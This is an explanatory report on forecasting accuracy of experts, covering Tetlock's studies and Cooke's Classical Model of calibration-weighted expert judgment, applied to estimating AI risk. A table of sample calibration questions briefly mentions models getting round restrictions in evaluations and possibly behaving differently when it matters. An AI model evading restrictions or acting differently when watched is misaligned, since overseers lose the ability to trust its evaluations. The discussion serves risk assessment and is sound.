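The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave the popular version of Tetlock's result when he wrote, in a passage that The New Atlantis quotes, that people who study a subject for a living make worse predictions than "dart-throwing monkeys" who spread their choices evenly. Tschoegl and Armstrong similarly say that the forecasters frequently did worse than if they had given all three outcomes equal odds, while Collins says that the experts barely beat equal odds. Tetlock has since objected to the popular version. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, he, Karvetski and colleagues write that the book did not show experts to be no better than chimps with darts, and that reviewers often exaggerated how badly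 the experts did.

A person can know something about a question and still score worse than chance. Suppose a forecaster picks the right one of three outcomes half the time, when guessing would succeed a third of the time, and always puts 90% on their pick and 5% on each of the others. The squared errors on the three outcomes add up to 0.865 on average. Giving all three outcomes equal odds scores 0.667, which is better because lower scores are better. If the forecaster had put 50% on their pick and 25% on each of the others, they would have scored 0.625 and beaten equal odds.

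Those numbers are invented, but Tetlock's experts were overconfident in this way. He told Knowledge at Wharton, a radio programme, that when they were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. A listener who knows this can treat "90%" as "70%" and still learn something from the forecast, though the popular version of the finding implies the forecast should be ignored.

### Fame and overconfidence

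Tetlock also found that experts in demand with the media were more overconfident than colleagues who "eked out existences far from the limelight". He thinks journalists select for confidence. A television producer will invite an expert who is sure that fundamentalists will soon seize power in Saudi Arabia over one who thinks, for several complicated reasons, that things will probably stay as they are. Fame might also make people overconfident. Either way, listeners should discount a famous commentator's stated confidence more than a lesser-known expert's.

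Style of thinking separated good forecasters from bad ones better than any other trait. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many small things and distrust grand theories. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. When events went against their predictions, foxes changed their beliefs by 59% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

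This should worry anyone who relies on eminent scientists, since many of them became eminent by pursuing one big idea for decades. In the book's opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, Tetlock says that good political judgment goes with the opposite of what the media prize in pundits and what science prizes in scientists. Science, he says, prizes the tenacity to reduce a complicated surface to something simple. But his participants were political and economic experts, so he didn't test whether prize-winning physicists think like hedgehogs about politics.

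The hedgehogs' errors went in different directions, so the average of their forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts. Foxes were also more prone to overestimate probabilities when Tetlock asked participants to break a question into detailed scenarios. One question, about the possible break-up of Canada, had separate branches for election results, referendums and economic downturns. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58 across all participants and 2.09 among the foxes. Someone who has just imagined a dozen detailed routes to an AI catastrophe may well overestimate the total probability for the same reason.

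### The dispute over the questions

The economist Bryan Caplan admires Tetlock's book but thinks it underrates experts. In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, he complains that its questions were too hard for experts and too easy for "chimps", meaning random guessers. He had already pointed out in *Tackling Tetlock* that Tetlock screened out "dumb" questions, which experts would have answered correctly and many other people would not. The three-outcome format also ruled out absurd guesses, such as an economy growing by a million per cent.

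Caplan published his critique in *Critical Review* in 2007, and the journal held a symposium on Tetlock's book in 2010. Some contributors argued that experts share a core of reliable knowledge about many policies, but that the public misses it because politicians quote whichever expert holds the most extreme view on their side. In *Judging Judgment*, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita agreed with Tetlock that forecasters should test their methods in public, but said that certain forecasting models had already passed such tests and had beaten the experts.

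Tetlock has conceded some of this. *Forecasting Tournaments* acknowledges that he did not design the original study to draw out the experts' best performance. Participants filled in a survey, probably off the top of their heads, and had nothing at stake. He also told Knowledge at Wharton that political experts are very good at asking questions and imagining possible futures, but go wrong when they act as if they could forecast as well.

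Tetlock has conceded less about hedgehogs. In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), he and the journalist Dan Gardner told the economist John Cochrane that each of his arguments in defense of hedgehogs had already been addressed in the book or the symposium. Tetlock had rescored the forecasts in several ways that might have helped hedgehogs. He allowed for harder questions, gave partial credit for near misses, and made allowances for people who said they had made "the right mistake" because it was better to warn too often than too seldom. Only implausibly generous credit for near misses closed the gap. Almost none of the participants offered that excuse on behalf of a rival.

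Caplan's objection is a strong argument against using the book to compare experts with the general public. It explains less well why specialists did no better than experts from other fields, because both groups faced the same questions. Still, specialist knowledge gives no advantage on questions too hard for anyone to answer well. A fairer test would use questions on which that knowledge should help.

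### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Tetlock had asked a few questions of that kind as a sideline to the main project. In 1988 and 1997, he asked small groups of forecasters which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which national borders would change through secession or a dispute with a neighbour. These things change slowly, so someone who understands them might be able to forecast them years ahead. The last forecasts came due in 2022, when Tetlock and colleagues scored them.

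Four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 specialized in nuclear weapons or their spread. Nine of the 34 specialized in borders and secession. The rest, whom the authors call generalists, were highly educated people working in other areas. The table shows average Brier scores (lower is better), with two mechanical forecasts for comparison. One is always "no change", and the other is always the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known at the time.

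| Subject and period | Specialists | Generalists | "No change" | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

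On nuclear weapons, the specialists' average error was about 40% lower than the generalists' (0.034 against 0.057). Both groups were well calibrated, but the specialists were better at telling likely countries from unlikely ones. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. The specialists' warnings were also more reliable. When they put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the generalists.

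Specialists averaged 0.097 on borders and generalists 0.092, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both groups beat the mechanical forecasts, so these events were partly predictable. But people who had written about secession and border disputes predicted them no better than other educated people.

According to the paper, the specialists' failure on borders is more plausibly explained by the science behind the subject than by poor working conditions. Participants had about a minute per country, hardly enough to use deep knowledge, but the nuclear specialists did well under the same pressure. The physics that determines which materials and equipment a country needs to build a bomb is well understood, while nobody has an equally good theory of what makes a border move. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but powerful forces deterred them, that India and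 Pakistan were on the edge of declaring themselves, and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. North Korea tested its first bomb nine years later. The pattern of forecasts suggests that this reasoning was common among the specialists and rare among the generalists.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The only new nuclear powers in the data are India, Pakistan and North Korea. The statistical test for nuclear weapons treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate results, though many are the same country over overlapping years, so it overstates the certainty that the specialists' lead was more than luck. The authors say that they chose easy questions in a calm period of history and that nobody should draw sweeping conclusions. I would conclude only that specialists can forecast better than informed outsiders, even decades ahead, on at least one subject with a firm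 technical basis.

### Peer esteem and accuracy

Colleagues might be better than television producers at recognising good judgment. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested this with 123 experts in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. Participants described their careers to one another, taking about a minute each in some workshops. Each participant then privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well everyone in the group, themselves included, would answer factual questions about the workshop's subject.

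For each workshop, the organisers took five to ten questions from sources such as unpublished results and regulators' databases, so that the answers existed but participants were unlikely to know them. Each person gave the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess, discussed the group's answers, and then answered again in private.

Experts' ratings of themselves correlated closely with their colleagues' ratings of them (0.68 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). Highly rated experts also tended to have more years of experience in all six workshops, and more publications in some of them. But the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Their correlations with accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 afterwards, and none was statistically significant.

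Esteem may still be weakly related to accuracy. Nine of the twelve correlations were positive, meaning that better-regarded experts tended to do better, and the average, weighted by workshop size, is about 0.18. The workshops were too small to detect a relationship that weak. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, and one workshop fell just short of that. Even if the relationship is real, a correlation of 0.18 means that esteem accounts for only about 3% of the differences in accuracy.

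Burgman and colleagues also call publications and experience unreliable guides to accuracy. Their data support this only indirectly, by correlating publications and experience with esteem, and esteem with accuracy. Their practical advice doesn't depend on this inference. In most of the workshops, the group's average after discussion was at least as accurate as its most respected member, and the only way to find the best individuals was to test them.

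### Scientists forecasting near their own fields

In April 2020, Gabriel Recchia and two colleagues at Cambridge asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 laypeople to predict four figures about the COVID-19 pandemic for the end of the year. The median expert expected 30,000 deaths in the United Kingdom and the median layperson 25,000. The official count was about 75,000.

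Experts were more accurate than laypeople, even those who scored best on a numeracy test, so skill with numbers alone didn't explain their advantage. But the experts were badly overconfident. On average, the ranges they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figure captured 1.8 of the four answers, when they should have captured three.

Social scientists did less well on their own subject. The Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of researchers, invited teams of social scientists to predict how measures such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and prejudice would change in the United States each month for a year. On average, the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical rules or the combined forecasts of about 800 members of the public. Teams did better if they included someone who had studied the topic, and if they used simple models based on past data.

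Specialist knowledge can even make forecasts worse. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* describes a test in which researchers forecast whether other laboratories could repeat published experiments. On average, they gave the experiments about a 75% chance of succeeding, but none of those with results at the time succeeded. Researchers scored 0.61 on studies in their own area and 0.52 on others. Lower scores are better, and answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25. The difference between the two groups of studies could be chance, but researchers were clearly more optimistic about their own area. Those whose work was cited more often were somewhat more accurate, which is a point in favour of eminence. However, because there were only a handful of experiments and all of them failed, the test mostly favoured pessimistic forecasters and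 can't show who was better at telling sound experiments from unsound ones.

### What eminence adds

Subject knowledge seems to improve forecasts when the subject has well-understood causes that outsiders don't know about, as with nuclear weapons and, to a lesser extent, an epidemic. Quick feedback helps too. Burgman and colleagues cite weather forecasters, who improve with experience because they find out the next day whether they were right. Where causes are poorly understood and feedback is slow, as with borders and social trends, informed outsiders and simple rules have done about as well as specialists.

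General forecasting skill helps with questions that a careful person can research in a few hours and that resemble many past cases, such as whether a government will fall this year. American intelligence agencies began sponsoring large tournaments on such questions in 2011. Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that participants forecast better after training in probability, when they worked in teams, and when the organisers grouped the best performers together. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that training improves accuracy by roughly 8 to 12%, and that choosing superforecasters improves it by 25 to 40%. The top of that second range is close to the advantage that nuclear specialists had over generalists, although the questions were too different for an exact comparison.

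A Nobel prize is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Larrick and Feiler report in *Expertise in Decision Making* that superior performance in one area transfers little to others.

If an official knows nothing else about two experts in the same field, the one whom colleagues respect more is likely to forecast slightly better. Once the official knows how well each expert understands the question and has forecast similar ones, these studies give no reason to add weight for eminence. Media fame is a reason to trust an expert's stated confidence less. None of the studies tested Nobel laureates as a group, so a small advantage could have gone unnoticed, but there are no scores to support a claim that laureates have a large one.

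### How far the results apply to AI

Parts of the AI risk question resemble questions on which Tetlock and others have scored forecasts. Whether a company or country can build a certain kind of system within five years is a little like whether a country can build a nuclear bomb, because it depends on chips, electricity and engineers. Specialists can track these, so they should have an advantage, though AI has no theory as settled as nuclear physics. Whether governments would cooperate to contain a dangerous system is more like the question about borders, and a specialist in international politics may do no better than a well-informed outsider. No one has scored forecasts on anything like the question of whether a very capable system would turn against its makers.

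Experts forecasting the epidemic in April 2020 faced a fast-growing process with no close precedent in their careers, as AI experts do, and most of them guessed too low. But the forecasters in Tetlock's long-range study overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated changes in borders. Since the errors don't run in one direction, an official can't correct for them by assuming that AI experts are underestimating the danger too.

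The closest thing to a scored forecast of catastrophe comes from the same study. In 1997 the 34 forecasters also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. On average, specialists in nuclear weapons said 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, and generalists said 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. That is very little evidence that they understood the risk better, because 25 years without nuclear use is less than 1.1 times as likely if the chance of use is 11% as it is if the chance is 18%. If somebody had used one before 2007, the generalists would have scored better, averaging 0.73 against 0.85 (lower is better). For the next hundred years, the two groups gave almost the same estimate, 40% and 42%.

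*The Probability Conflation*, a reply to an earlier article by Tetlock and others, argues that expert judgment fails to reflect the risk of rare extreme events and that forecasting tournaments don't fit the methods used to assess them. Tetlock and colleagues accept part of this criticism and recommend logarithmic scoring for such questions, because it penalizes people far more heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens. Their own forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of the answers on nuclear weapons and borders were zero. On that scale, experts who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3% would have given the same answer as those who put it at one in a million.

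## Weighting experts by their answers to calibration questions

An official who has to decide this year can test experts with calibration questions rather than wait for their forecasts to come due, which took up to 25 years for some of Tetlock's. These questions come from the experts' own field, and the organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. The experts answer them along with the real questions, and if they do well, their answers to the real questions get more weight.

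The best-known method of this kind is the Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. It is a form of structured expert judgment, a formal procedure for eliciting and combining experts' probabilities. Analysts have used it on nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions, food poisoning and melting ice sheets.

### From three percentiles to a weight

Experts answer every question with three numbers. For one calibration question in a study of food-borne illness at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, experts had to estimate how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples that inspectors had tested for salmonella in 2016 were positive. Suppose an expert answers 50, 150 and 400. The 50 is their 5th percentile, meaning they see a 5% chance that the true number is lower. The 150 is their median, so they think the true number is equally likely to be higher or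 lower. The 400 is their 95th percentile, meaning they see a 5% chance that the true number is higher.

The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert's percentiles are right, over many questions 5% of the true answers will fall in the bottom bin, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the top one. The true number of positive samples was 200, which falls in this expert's third bin.

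Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the formula for how far an expert's results depart from those shares:

mismatch = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

Here N is the number of calibration questions, and s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true answers that fell in each bin. An empty bin adds nothing. The mismatch is zero if the shares are exactly 5, 45, 45 and 5%.

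The calibration score is the p-value of this mismatch, the probability that an expert whose percentiles were right would do at least this badly by chance. Analysts calculate it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, illustrate the idea with a simpler count. An expert whose 90% ranges were well calibrated would still have three or more of ten true answers fall outside them 7% of the time, four or more about 1% of the time, and five or more 0.2% of the time.

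An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, which would be no use to anyone. The Classical Model therefore also scores how much information the ranges contain:

information = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

This time r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the whole scale that the four bins cover. The scale is usually the smallest range that includes every expert's percentiles and the true answer, plus 10% at each end. For a percentage, it can run from 0 to 100. An expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 on that scale scores zero, because those percentiles spread belief evenly across it. Narrower ranges score higher whether or not they contain the true answer. The analyst averages this score over all the questions.

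The expert's weight is then:

weight = calibration score × information score, or 0 if the calibration score is below a cutoff

The analyst divides each weight by the total so that the weights add up to 1, then uses them to average the experts' probability distributions. To choose the cutoff, analysts usually try each possible value, score the resulting average as if it were one more expert, and keep the value whose average scores best. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, explains that the cutoff also has the theoretical purpose of ensuring that experts who want the highest score in a long test can do no better than to state what they really believe.

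### Two experts and ten questions

Suppose expert A, whom few people have heard of, and expert B, who is eminent, answer the same ten calibration questions. An expert with perfect percentiles would expect half a true answer in each outer bin and four and a half in each inner one. A's true answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the bins, and B's fall 4, 1, 1 and 4. Their mismatches are:

- A: 20 × [0.2 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45)] = 20 × (0.139 − 0.094) = 0.89
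- B: 20 × [0.8 × ln(0.4/0.05) + 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.45)] = 20 × (1.664 − 0.301) = 27.3

B was also more confident. Suppose that A typically answers 30, 50 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, while B answers 40, 50 and 60.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 4, 1, 1, 4 |
| Mismatch | 0.89 | 27.3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.000005 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 |
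| Product | 0.46 | 0.000006 |
| Share of the weight with no cutoff | 99.999% | 0.001% |

B's ranges are half as wide as A's, which doubles the information score but makes almost no difference to the weight. To match A's weight, B would need an information score of nearly 90,000, but the highest among 322 experts in older studies that Hanea and Nane examined was 3.81. Cooke designed the scores so that experts can't make up for bad calibration by sounding sure. Within a panel, information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of three, while calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands or millions. With any ordinary cutoff, B gets no weight.

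B may still know a great deal. The calibration score depends on which bin the truth falls in, not on how far it is from the median, so B's medians could be closer to the truth than A's. B might have passed by giving the same medians with wider ranges. But B misjudged how wrong those medians might be, and an official who wants to know the chance of a disaster needs experts who can judge that well.

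Small differences between scores mean little. With ten questions, nobody can score higher than A's 0.83, because a perfect score would require half an answer in some bins. An expert whose ranges contain all ten true answers gets 0.55. Hanea and Nane also describe an expert whose answers match those of someone like A, except that four medians are exactly right. The method counts those four true answers in the bin below the median, so the score drops to 0.39 even though this expert is more accurate. They advise treating the scores as rough levels, partly because the chi-squared curve is a poor approximation with so few questions.

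Colson and Cooke describe a study that used this method in the Great Lakes region. Researchers asked nine specialists how much foreign species arriving by ship had cost the region's fisheries and water users. That cost depends on what the lakes would be like if the species had never come, which nobody can observe. The 13 calibration questions covered figures such as the weight of fish landed commercially in 2006, which government agencies had not yet published.

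All nine experts had strong professional records, but their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about two in a billion. The expert who gave the narrowest ranges on the real questions had the worst calibration score, and the one who gave the widest had the best. Only two experts received any weight, 65% and 35%. Their weighted average scored 0.93 for calibration, compared with 0.04 for an equal-weight average of all nine. The two methods gave similar median estimates of the damage, but the equal-weight ranges were about a third wider.

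### Whether performance weighting beats equal weighting

Equal weighting is the natural rival, since it needs no test and offends nobody. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared the two in 33 studies that analysts had carried out for governments and other clients between 2006 and March 2015. They scored each combination of experts by the product of calibration and information. Performance weighting came out ahead in all but one study. (Their 2018 article says 31 of 33, because it counts only a version of the weights that varies from question to question.)

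Most of the experts in these studies did badly on the test. Only 87 of 320, or 27%, had a calibration score above 0.05, the usual threshold in statistics, and about a third scored below 0.0001. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reports almost the same share, 133 of 516, or 26%, after adding newer studies. It also reports that the best and worst calibration scores in a panel generally differ by a factor of at least 10,000. An official who picks one specialist by reputation will therefore probably get someone whose stated ranges are wrong, though most panels include at least one person whose ranges are acceptable.

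The analysts used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them, which makes the result for the 33 studies less impressive than it looks. Cross-validation is a fairer check because it sets the weights with some of the calibration questions and scores the combinations on the others. When a study had ten questions, Colson and Cooke set the weights using eight, scored both methods on the remaining two, and averaged the results over all 45 ways of choosing the two. Performance weighting still did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the methods were equally good.

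When Colson and Cooke used the same questions to weight the experts and to test the results, the typical performance-weighted score was 3.4 times the equal-weight score, but in cross-validation it was only 1.4 times. Performance weighting was no longer better calibrated, scoring about three quarters as well as equal weighting on that measure, and it led only because its ranges were twice as informative. Narrower ranges help an engineer decide how thick to build a wall, but they are less useful to an official worried about a rare disaster, who mainly needs ranges that include it.

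In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in cross-validation in 42 of them, a result so lopsided that it would occur by chance less than once in five million times. On the questions held back, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weighting and 0.54 for equal weighting. Neither score is bad, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5.

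These comparisons judge performance weighting by the scores it was built to improve. Some critics would rather use the Brier score, or ask which method's median is closer to the truth. Cooke rejects the Brier score and similar rules for this purpose. If someone says "50%" before each of 100 coin tosses, their total score is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100, although 100 heads would show that their forecasts were plainly wrong about the coin.

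Performance weighting has a smaller advantage on medians. In an earlier cross-validation that Colson and Cooke discuss, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median in 74% of 75 million comparisons, but these reused the same questions from only 62 studies many times. In the 49 studies, averaging the experts' medians gave errors typically 65% larger than the performance-weighted median did, and 46% larger than the median of an equal-weight average of their full distributions did. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and averaging whole distributions, and weighting by performance reduced the typical error by only about another 12%.

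### Whether the differences are luck

Equal weighting would be the sensible choice if experts' scores differed only because some were tired, distracted or unlucky with the questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling answers. If 15 experts have each answered ten questions, the analyst takes all 15 answers to question one and deals them out at random to 15 imaginary experts, then does the same for every other question. If the real experts' scores differ only by luck, the imaginary experts' scores should differ by about as much.

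The researchers shuffled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. In 42 panels, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in most of the shuffled versions, and in 20 it was higher than in 95% of them. Only two or three panels would have passed that level by luck. Very low scores were especially hard to reproduce by shuffling. Someone like expert B scores very low by being overconfident on many questions, and shuffling gives some of those answers to other people.

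Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. That estimate is rough because they got it by adding up p-values, and a p-value is not the probability that luck explains a result. Their test also covers only one sitting. It shows that experts who were overconfident about some questions that day tended to be overconfident about the others, but it doesn't show that the habit would last for years or carry over to another subject.

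### How far to trust the weights

Cooke accepts that ten questions can reveal only gross differences between experts, but defends the number as a compromise that avoids exhausting them. That is reasonable when experts are as far apart as A and B, but many experts are only moderately overconfident, and a short test will miss them. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports simulations in which even 30 unrelated questions detected only about two-thirds of experts whose ranges were 65% of the correct width.

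A client who pays for a panel of ten may also object to getting the opinion of one. One expert received all the weight in 13 of the 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, or in 15 under the version that keeps each expert's weight the same on every question. Defenders answer that adding a second good expert often widens the ranges without improving calibration. The experts with no weight still help to set the scale for each question, and the analyst records their reasons. In the cross-validation of the 49 studies, performance weighting had a bigger lead where it relied on a single expert.

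The chosen expert can depend on which calibration questions the analyst asked. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights with every possible set of 13 of those questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and the weights of seven of them ranged from 0 to 1. They conclude that cross-validation supports the general method, not the particular weights from any one study.

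A simple way to reduce these swings is to drop the optimised cutoff and weight every expert in proportion to their score. In Calleo's simulations, weights without a cutoff had errors on new questions 14 to 19% smaller than equal weights did, while the errors of optimised weights ranged from 6% smaller to 1% larger. Simulated experts behave as the programmer decides, so these results don't settle the matter for real panels, but they are a good reason to report results with and without the cutoff.

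Calleo's main concern is that the mismatch formula treats calibration questions as separate pieces of evidence when they are often related. In one study of political violence, eight of the 21 questions were about the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, one for each region of the world. If attacks had surged everywhere that year, an expert who didn't foresee the surge could have missed all eight for the same reason. Calleo estimates that the 21 questions contained about as much information as 11 unrelated ones, although the estimate ranges from 8 to 15 depending on the assumptions. In two similar studies, 18 questions were equivalent to about 13 unrelated ones, and 20 were equivalent to about 11.

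Related questions make experts look worse than they are. In the most extreme of Calleo's simulations, 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05. Multiplying the mismatch by the fraction of the questions that count as separate corrects for this. If A and B's ten questions counted as only five, B's mismatch would fall from 27.3 to 13.6 and B's score would rise more than six-hundredfold, to 0.0035. A's score would rise to 0.93, so B would still have less than 1% of the weight. B's errors also went in both directions, which a single surprise would not usually cause.

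Some studies have found no clear advantage for performance weighting. According to Colson and Cooke, the decision analyst Robert Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Other researchers used the same approach on 28 studies and found a significant advantage, but the advantage disappeared when they extended the analysis to 40 studies.

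Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting, and they use a coin to show why. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, the experts have done equally well, so they get equal weight and their average forecast is 50%. Now remove one of the tails. The first expert appears to have done better and gets four times the weight of the second, so the weighted average gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. Whichever toss is removed, the weights shift towards the expert who was wrong about it.

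Leaving out 20% of the questions reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, so the cross-validation results may understate the method's advantage. However, Cooke invented the method and co-wrote most of the studies that support it. The method also clearly failed in some studies. In a San Diego study on surgical procedures, performance weighting looked better than equal weighting on the full set of questions but did worse in cross-validation, however many questions the researchers used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke suggest using equal weights in such cases.

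Weighting can't help much if nobody on the panel is well calibrated. In Cooke's 2022 update, which covers 58 studies, a Spanish panel on antibiotic resistance scored below 0.0001 with either kind of weighting. Performance weighting did better in 53 of the 58 when the same questions were used to set and judge the weights, but the exceptions included the study of political violence and one about oil. These exceptions suggest caution with AI risk, since that question is partly about how governments and companies will behave. They don't show that the method fails on politics, because performance weighting did better on a geopolitics panel.

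### What makes a good calibration question

The method assumes that people who do well on the calibration questions will also do well on the real ones. Colson and Cooke warn against general knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice. Experts answer those no better than other people, and their scores don't predict how well they will do on questions in their field. The calibration questions should require experts to reason their way to a range, as the real questions will, rather than remember a fact.

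Hanea and Nane rank calibration questions by subject and by timing:

| | Answer not yet available to anyone | Answer exists, but the experts don't know it |
|---|---|---|
| **Same subject as the real question** | Best | Acceptable |
| **Neighbouring subject** | Acceptable | Last resort |

Suppose a panel meets in November 2019 to estimate how many European children will be unvaccinated in 2030. The best kind of calibration question would be one about the rate in recent years, which the World Health Organization will publish in December. Sometimes the subject is too new for such a question. Researchers studying how a parasite would affect an oyster species it had only recently reached had no data on that pair, so they asked experts about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same oyster species.

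The calibration questions should also have the same format as the real ones. Hanea and Nane cite studies in which experts who gave good ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how two quantities vary together. They advise against mixing questions about quantities with yes-or-no questions. The Classical Model has a version for yes-or-no questions, but analysts have rarely used it, and it needs many more calibration questions.

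Cooke originally recommended eight to ten calibration questions, while Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 real questions. If the subject spans several disciplines, the test should draw on each of them, or each discipline should have its own panel. Specialists in the subject should help write the calibration questions, but they can't then serve on the panel. Analysts should also publish these questions, because readers have no reason to accept the weights unless they think the questions are a fair test of the subject.

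### Testing eminent outsiders on AI

An eminent outsider can receive a performance weight only by taking the test. Burgman and colleagues found that the respect of colleagues is a poor substitute, and so are fame and citations. Some laureates will refuse to take the test, but a refusal is weak evidence of how well they would have done, so the official should treat their statements as untested rather than give them a score of zero.

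Those who agree to answer calibration questions need some training first. Few physicists or religious leaders have been asked for a 5th percentile, and someone who misunderstands the format could fail for that reason alone. Practice questions with feedback and an interviewer who can explain what a range means both help. Cooke and colleagues advise against mailing questionnaires to a long list of experts and using whatever comes back. Open letters and newspaper interviews are even less suitable, because they rarely contain ranges.

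The organisers also have to choose which part of the AI question to test: capability, systems turning on their makers, misuse or safeguards. An economist who studies regulation might do well on questions about safeguards and badly on ones about AI models. One overall score would hide this, so each part needs its own test and its own weights. Possible calibration questions include these:

| Part of the question | Possible calibration question | Main weakness |
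|---|---|---|
| Capability | What share of the tasks in a named test will the best public model complete on 1 June? | Answers to such questions all depend on how fast AI improves |
| Capability | How much will a named company report spending on data centres next quarter? | Spending is only one cause of progress |
| Turning on its makers | In an evaluation not yet published, in what share of trials did the model get round a restriction? | A model may behave differently when it matters |
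| Misuse | In a trial about to report, what share of novices completed a laboratory task with a chatbot's help? | Real attackers differ from volunteers |
| Safeguards | Of the faults inspectors found at chemical plants last year, what share had the owners fixed within six months? | AI companies may not behave like chemical companies |

The questions about capability are the easiest to write and the closest to the best category in Hanea and Nane's ranking, since new results appear every few months. An official could ask a laureate these questions in January and score the answers by the summer. The question about chemical plants is a last resort in the ranking, because it concerns a neighbouring subject and its answer already exists. The test would therefore be weaker on the part of the problem where outsiders may have the most to add than on the part that AI engineers know best.

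AI questions probably also have the problem Calleo describes. If models suddenly improve, scores on every test, spending and the number of incidents may all rise together. Calleo shows that if the surprises behind the answers have correlations of at least 0.25 with one another (where 1 means they always move together), no number of such questions can be worth more than about 15 unrelated ones. Forty questions about test scores would mostly measure whether an expert had guessed the speed of AI progress that year. A mixture of questions about technology, business, accidents and law would be better, with dates spread over several years if the official can wait.

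An excellent score would show only that an expert's ranges are reliable for ordinary quantities. Catastrophe is a yes-or-no event, and turning it into a quantity doesn't solve the problem. If the organisers ask how many people AI will have killed by 2050, experts who disagree greatly about a small chance of catastrophe could give identical answers, because the catastrophe lies beyond the 95th percentile for all of them. The ten-point steps in Tetlock's long-range study could hide the same kind of disagreement.

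The Classical Model is therefore better suited to estimating quantities related to the events that lead up to a catastrophe. The panel could ask by what year AI systems will be able to do a particular dangerous task, or in what share of serious incidents a company's safeguards will fail during the next five years. Weighting those answers by test performance would be reasonable if the test questions were similar enough to the ones the panel asks. Someone would still have to judge how likely such failures are to end in catastrophe, and the test gives no direct evidence about who would judge that well.

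## Tournaments and expert panels on AI risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock runs with Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It paid 169 experts and superforecasters to estimate the chance that AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers would kill a tenth of humanity, or nearly everyone, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger recalls that people who wanted such numbers often cited a table in *The Precipice* that gave the estimates of one philosopher, the book's author Toby Ord.

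### The 2022 tournament

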